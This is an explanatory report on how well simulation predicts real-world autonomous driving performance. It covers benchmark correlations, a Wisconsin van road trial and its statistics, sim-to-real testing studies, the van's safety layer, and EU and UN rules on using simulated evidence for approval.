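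NAVSIM scores predict closed-loop results much better than displacement error does. Wang and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.90 between the NAVSIM and Bench2Drive scores of eight systems. *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports that scores from NAVSIM's second version correlate strongly with closed-loop scores in the nuPlan simulator, while displacement error has almost no correlation with them. Both studies compare one benchmark with another, so they do not show that any of these benchmarks predicts driving on a road.

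NAVSIM also gives the policy little or no feedback. *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) explains that in the first version, the policy plans once and never sees the result. The second version adds images from positions the car might have reached, but they were rendered in advance.

The 2026 AlpaSim challenge, which KE:SAI organised with NVIDIA and the Hong Kong group OpenDriveLab, tests driving policies in closed loop. Policies have to fit into 16 GiB of graphics memory and should produce a new plan every 0.1 seconds. The organisers run them on thousands of private scenes from ten countries. Every team gets the same number of official submissions, which limits how much teams can tune their policies to the test.

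On one of the challenge's two tracks, a drive scores zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or strays 4 metres or more from its route. Otherwise the score is the car's progress relative to the human driver's, divided by 0.8 and capped at 1. A car that covers 60% of the human's distance scores 0.75.

Gao and colleagues ran several policies on both benchmarks. The AlpaSim scores come from their own 433 test scenes.

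| Policy | NAVSIM, first version (out of 100) | AlpaSim (out of 1) |
|---|---|---|
| DrivoR | 93.7 | 0.349 |
| WA-JEPA | 91.7 | 0.331 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 0.185 |
| The organisers' baseline | 88.6 | 0.774 |
| Lao Siji | 88.5 | 0.907 |

The two policies with the lowest NAVSIM scores are by far the best in AlpaSim. Closed-loop training may explain this, but both policies also trained on scenes from the dataset this test draws from, which the other three did not, and Gao's team tuned Lao Siji on the test scenes themselves. An earlier version of Lao Siji came third in the challenge's private ranking, which is fairer evidence.

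AlpaSim still leaves out the physical car. In July 2026 KE:SAI presented a research vehicle for studying problems such as sensor noise and calibration.

### The Wisconsin road trial

Huang and colleagues tested their van on two streets in Madison on 23 December 2025. It drove 20 trials in each of three scenarios, with a safety driver on board and a speed limit of 15 kilometres per hour. A trial failed if the driver had to prevent a collision or a traffic violation, or if the van did not finish in time. The team compared their policy with its predecessor, VLM-RL, which used the same camera processing and controls but was trained with a simpler reward.

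| Scenario | Successes, main policy | 95% interval | Successes, VLM-RL | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a vehicle that changes speed | 18 of 20 | 70–97% | 14 of 20 | 48–85% |
| Passing a parked vehicle and cones | 16 of 20 | 58–92% | 5 of 20 | 11–47% |
| Stopping at a stop sign, sometimes with a pedestrian nearby | 15 of 20 | 53–89% | 2 of 20 | 3–30% |

The intervals show which true success rates are compatible with the counts. They come from Wilson's formula, where p is the observed rate, n the number of trials and z = 1.96:

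(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For 18 successes in 20 trials, this gives a success rate of 0.836 ± 0.137, so a policy that fails three times in ten could have produced the best result in the table.

The differences in the second and third scenarios are much too large to be chance. The difference in the first could be chance, since two equally good policies would still differ by four or more successes in about a quarter of such comparisons. At the stop sign, the driver intervened in 4 trials with the main policy and in 16 with VLM-RL. The remaining failures, one with the main policy and two with VLM-RL, must have been trials where the van did not finish in time.

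Wilson's formula assumes that the trials are independent, but these took place on the same streets under the same conditions. The intervals therefore reflect chance variation on that day, but not the effects of rain, darkness or another neighbourhood. Each policy on the van was also trained only once, so retraining might change the gap between them. Huang and colleagues describe the trial as a proof of concept.

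The main policy succeeded in 49 of 60 trials on the road (82%) but in only 8 of 30 in CARLA (27%). It did better on the road because those trials were easier, with one hazard at a time on straight or gently curved streets, whereas the simulated routes had dense traffic and traffic lights. To measure how much performance the policy lost in transfer, the team would have to simulate the same three scenarios on the same streets.

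### What a run without interventions proves

If interventions happen at random, λ times per kilometre on average, the probability of driving d kilometres without one is e^(−λd). This falls to 5% when λd is about 3, so a run of d kilometres without an intervention rules out only rates above about 3/d at 95% confidence, a result known as the rule of three.

For MILER's 17.3 kilometres, the upper limit on the intervention rate is 0.17 per kilometre, or about one every 6 kilometres. To show that a policy needs at most one intervention every 500 kilometres, a team would have to drive 1,500 kilometres without any. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 130 million kilometres driven, so showing that a policy matches that rate would take about 390 million kilometres without a death. In their 2026 review, Lambertenghi and colleagues also put the requirement at hundreds of millions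 of kilometres and add that a software change can require new evidence.

The intervention rate is also very uncertain when there are only a few interventions. Four interventions in 400 kilometres is an average of one every 100 kilometres, with a 95% confidence interval of one every 39 to one every 370 kilometres.

The table lists road trials from earlier sections. Not all of these policies learned in simulation.

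| Trial | Vehicle | Speed | Distance or trials | Interventions or other result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and colleagues, 2018 | One-fifth-scale truck | About 11 km/h | 2.8 km | One serious infraction, ten mild |
| Bewley and colleagues, 2018 | Car | 10 km/h | 3 km on a 250 m road | None |
| Osiński and colleagues, 2019 | Car | 15–30 km/h | Over 400 drives, ten policies | Reported as share driven autonomously |
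| NVIDIA, 2020 (trained on recordings) | Car | Motorway speeds | Not comparable | One per 500 km or so |
| comma.ai, 2025 | Users' own cars | Ordinary traffic | About 87,000 trips | System on for 48% or 52% of the distance |
| Steinecker and colleagues, 2025 | Car | Up to about 40 km/h | 1.9 km | Reported as tracking error |
| Huang and colleagues, 2025 | Van | Up to 15 km/h | 60 trials | 4 in the 20 stop-sign trials |
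| Steinecker and colleagues, 2026 (MILER) | Two vehicles, 1.8 and 2.5 tonnes | Up to 33.6 km/h | 17.3 km on a 3 km track | None |

MILER has the strongest result without interventions, although it comes from a single track. The comma.ai trial is the only one here with a large amount of ordinary traffic, and its measure depends partly on how often people chose to switch the system on.

### Whether simulated failures predict real ones

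*Mind the Gap!* (Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella, 2021) studied whether a simulator can predict which tests a real car will fail. If it could, teams would need far fewer road trials. The study used a 1:16-scale Donkey Car on an 11-metre indoor track, and a simulated copy of both. The researchers trained three lane-keeping network designs, with one version of each for the simulator and another for the real car. All six networks could drive 50 laps without leaving the track.

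The team then distorted the camera images during the drive with effects such as blur, noise and fog, in 285 cases in each environment. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of cases, worse on the real car in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. With patterns designed to mislead the networks, however, the simulated car did worse in 16 of 36 cases and the real car did worse in none.

The cases that pass in simulation matter most for safety. Of the 86 cases without a failure in simulation, 25 (29%) failed on the real car. Stocco and colleagues found that the network's uncertainty could help identify these cases. They estimated it by switching off random parts of the network and measuring how much its steering varied. Testing on the real car only the 42 cases with higher uncertainty would have caught 21 of the 25 failures.

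Stocco and colleagues found that the distributions of steering angles were statistically indistinguishable between simulation and the real track, but the cars' lateral positions differed. The real car has no sensor for lateral position, so the team trained a network to estimate it from an image. They trained it on simulated images translated into realistic ones, with the simulator's exact offsets as labels. Its average error on real images was 2.3 centimetres on a track 52 centimetres wide. The real test images came from the same five lateral positions as the training images, so the error between those positions is less certain. The team suggests using such an estimate as a reward, which would let small research cars continue reinforcement learning on a real track.

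Mixed reality testing keeps the real car and its sensors but draws virtual obstacles into the sensor data. In 2025 tests with a model car, Lambertenghi and colleagues found that mixed reality produced the same number of failures as reality in every setup, including those where pure simulation was wrong. The method avoids real collisions with obstacles, but it still needs the physical car and cameras around the track to locate the car.

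Newer studies also find that a pass in simulation is weak evidence of real-world performance. In *Generalizable Robustness Testing of DNN-Based Robotic Navigation Systems via XAI-Guided Search* (2026), simulation identified 67% of the disturbances that made a physical robot fail and missed the other 28. *Training-Independent Validation of a Learning-Based Controller for Stunt Maneuvers* (2026) compares a simulator with a real vehicle in manoeuvres such as the J-turn, where a reversing car spins to face the other way. The simulator gave 3.5 to 11 times the real peak sideways acceleration, up to about 4.9 g, which no tyre can produce on asphalt. It also gave only about a tenth of the real body roll, so a rollover check based on it would be far too optimistic.

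Testing a policy in a second simulator can reveal transfer problems before it runs on a real vehicle. Duckietown's *Sim-to-Sim-to-Real Transfer for Small Autonomous Vehicles* summarises a project at Delft University of Technology in which Jurriaan Buitenweg trained policies in CARLA, tested them in the simpler Duckietown simulator and then ran them on a small robot car. Results in the Duckietown simulator roughly predicted real performance, but not reliably enough to replace real tests. Training in the Duckietown simulator and testing in CARLA worked much less well.

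Simulation can also make a small number of real trials more informative. *Sim2Val* (2025) pairs each real event with a simulated replay made up of two seconds of recording followed by eight seconds of closed-loop driving. If the replayed events are easier than the average of many other simulated events, the real ones were probably easy too, so the method lowers its estimate of real performance. With enough simulated events, the variance of the estimate falls to 1 − ρ² of its original value, where ρ is the correlation between simulated and real results. At a correlation of 0.8, 20 real trials would be as informative as about 56 without simulation.

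The correlation between simulated and real-world results has to be measured for each kind of test. Practitioners in *In the Driver's Seat* pointed out that a simulator good enough for testing planning may be unsuitable for testing perception or hardware timing.

### What a safety layer has to measure

Simulation cannot rule out failures on the road, so teams limit what the policy can do in road tests. On the Wisconsin van, a separate program checks every command and can override the policy.

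| Safeguard | What it has to measure |
|---|---|
| Speed cap of 15 km/h | Wheel speed |
| Limit on how fast the steering changes | Steering angle |
| Braking if the van is more than 0.8 m from the lane centre | Lateral offset |
| Braking if an obstacle is too close | Distance to the obstacle |
| Braking outside a permitted area | Position, to within a few metres |
| Release of control when the driver takes over | Force on the steering wheel |

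It also brakes if the camera or the vehicle's data connection fails, or if the policy returns an invalid number.

The offset limit is the weakest safeguard because the safety program takes the lane centre from the same camera-derived map that the policy uses. If the map puts the lane a metre too far to the right, the policy steers to the wrong place and the safety program does not detect the error. The van has three lidars and a radar that the policy does not use, so the team could build an independent check without new hardware.

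The 0.8-metre limit is also loose for a vehicle as wide as a Ford Transit, which is about 2.06 metres wide without its mirrors. At that offset in a 3.5-metre lane, the van's side is already about 8 centimetres over the line before the program reacts.

The speed cap reduces the harm from a crash and also shortens the distance the van needs to stop. If the driver takes one second to react and the van brakes at 5 metres per second squared, it stops in about 6 metres from 15 kilometres per hour and about 19 metres from 35, the policy's maximum. The camera-derived map reaches only about 20 metres, so at 35 the van would need nearly all of that range to stop.

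The program also sets the steering to zero in an emergency stop, so the van brakes in a straight line. On a bend with a 50-metre radius, this moves the van about 3 centimetres off its path when it brakes from 15 kilometres per hour, but 0.9 metres when it brakes from 35. The safety layer would need a redesign before the van could drive at the policy's full speed.

The 49 successes are the combined result of the policy and its safety layer, so the trial does not show whether the policy would have kept to safe speeds on its own. In the replayed recordings, the policy commanded more than 30 kilometres per hour on a clear road. During the trials, the speed cap and the vehicle ahead kept the van much slower.

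### When regulators accept simulation as evidence

European rules do not restrict where a manufacturer trains a policy. They apply when it uses simulated tests to argue that the finished vehicle is safe. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, in force since 2022, governs the approval of fully automated vehicles and allows such tests if the manufacturer shows that the simulation is credible. It has to cover five properties:

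- capability: what the simulation can do, and the risks of relying on it
- accuracy: how well it reproduces measured data
- correctness: whether the software and its input data are sound
- usability: the training and experience its users need
- fitness for purpose: whether it suits the roads, conditions and system under assessment.

The manufacturer has to compare simulated results with physical tests, and approval also involves tests of the real vehicle. UN Regulation 157, which covers automated lane keeping, likewise requires manufacturers to show that simulated and physical results agree.

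The UN's forum for vehicle regulations scheduled a June 2026 vote on a wider regulation for automated driving systems. New UN regulations take effect only after a waiting period of about six months, so one adopted in June would not yet apply in early December 2026. The draft regulation builds on the UN's guidelines for testing automated vehicles, which use the same five properties.

Under rules like these, even a large number of simulated kilometres is weak evidence without physical comparisons. For example, to use GIGAFLOW's 3 million kilometres between incidents for approval, a manufacturer would have to show that the simulated drivers behave like the people its cars will meet.
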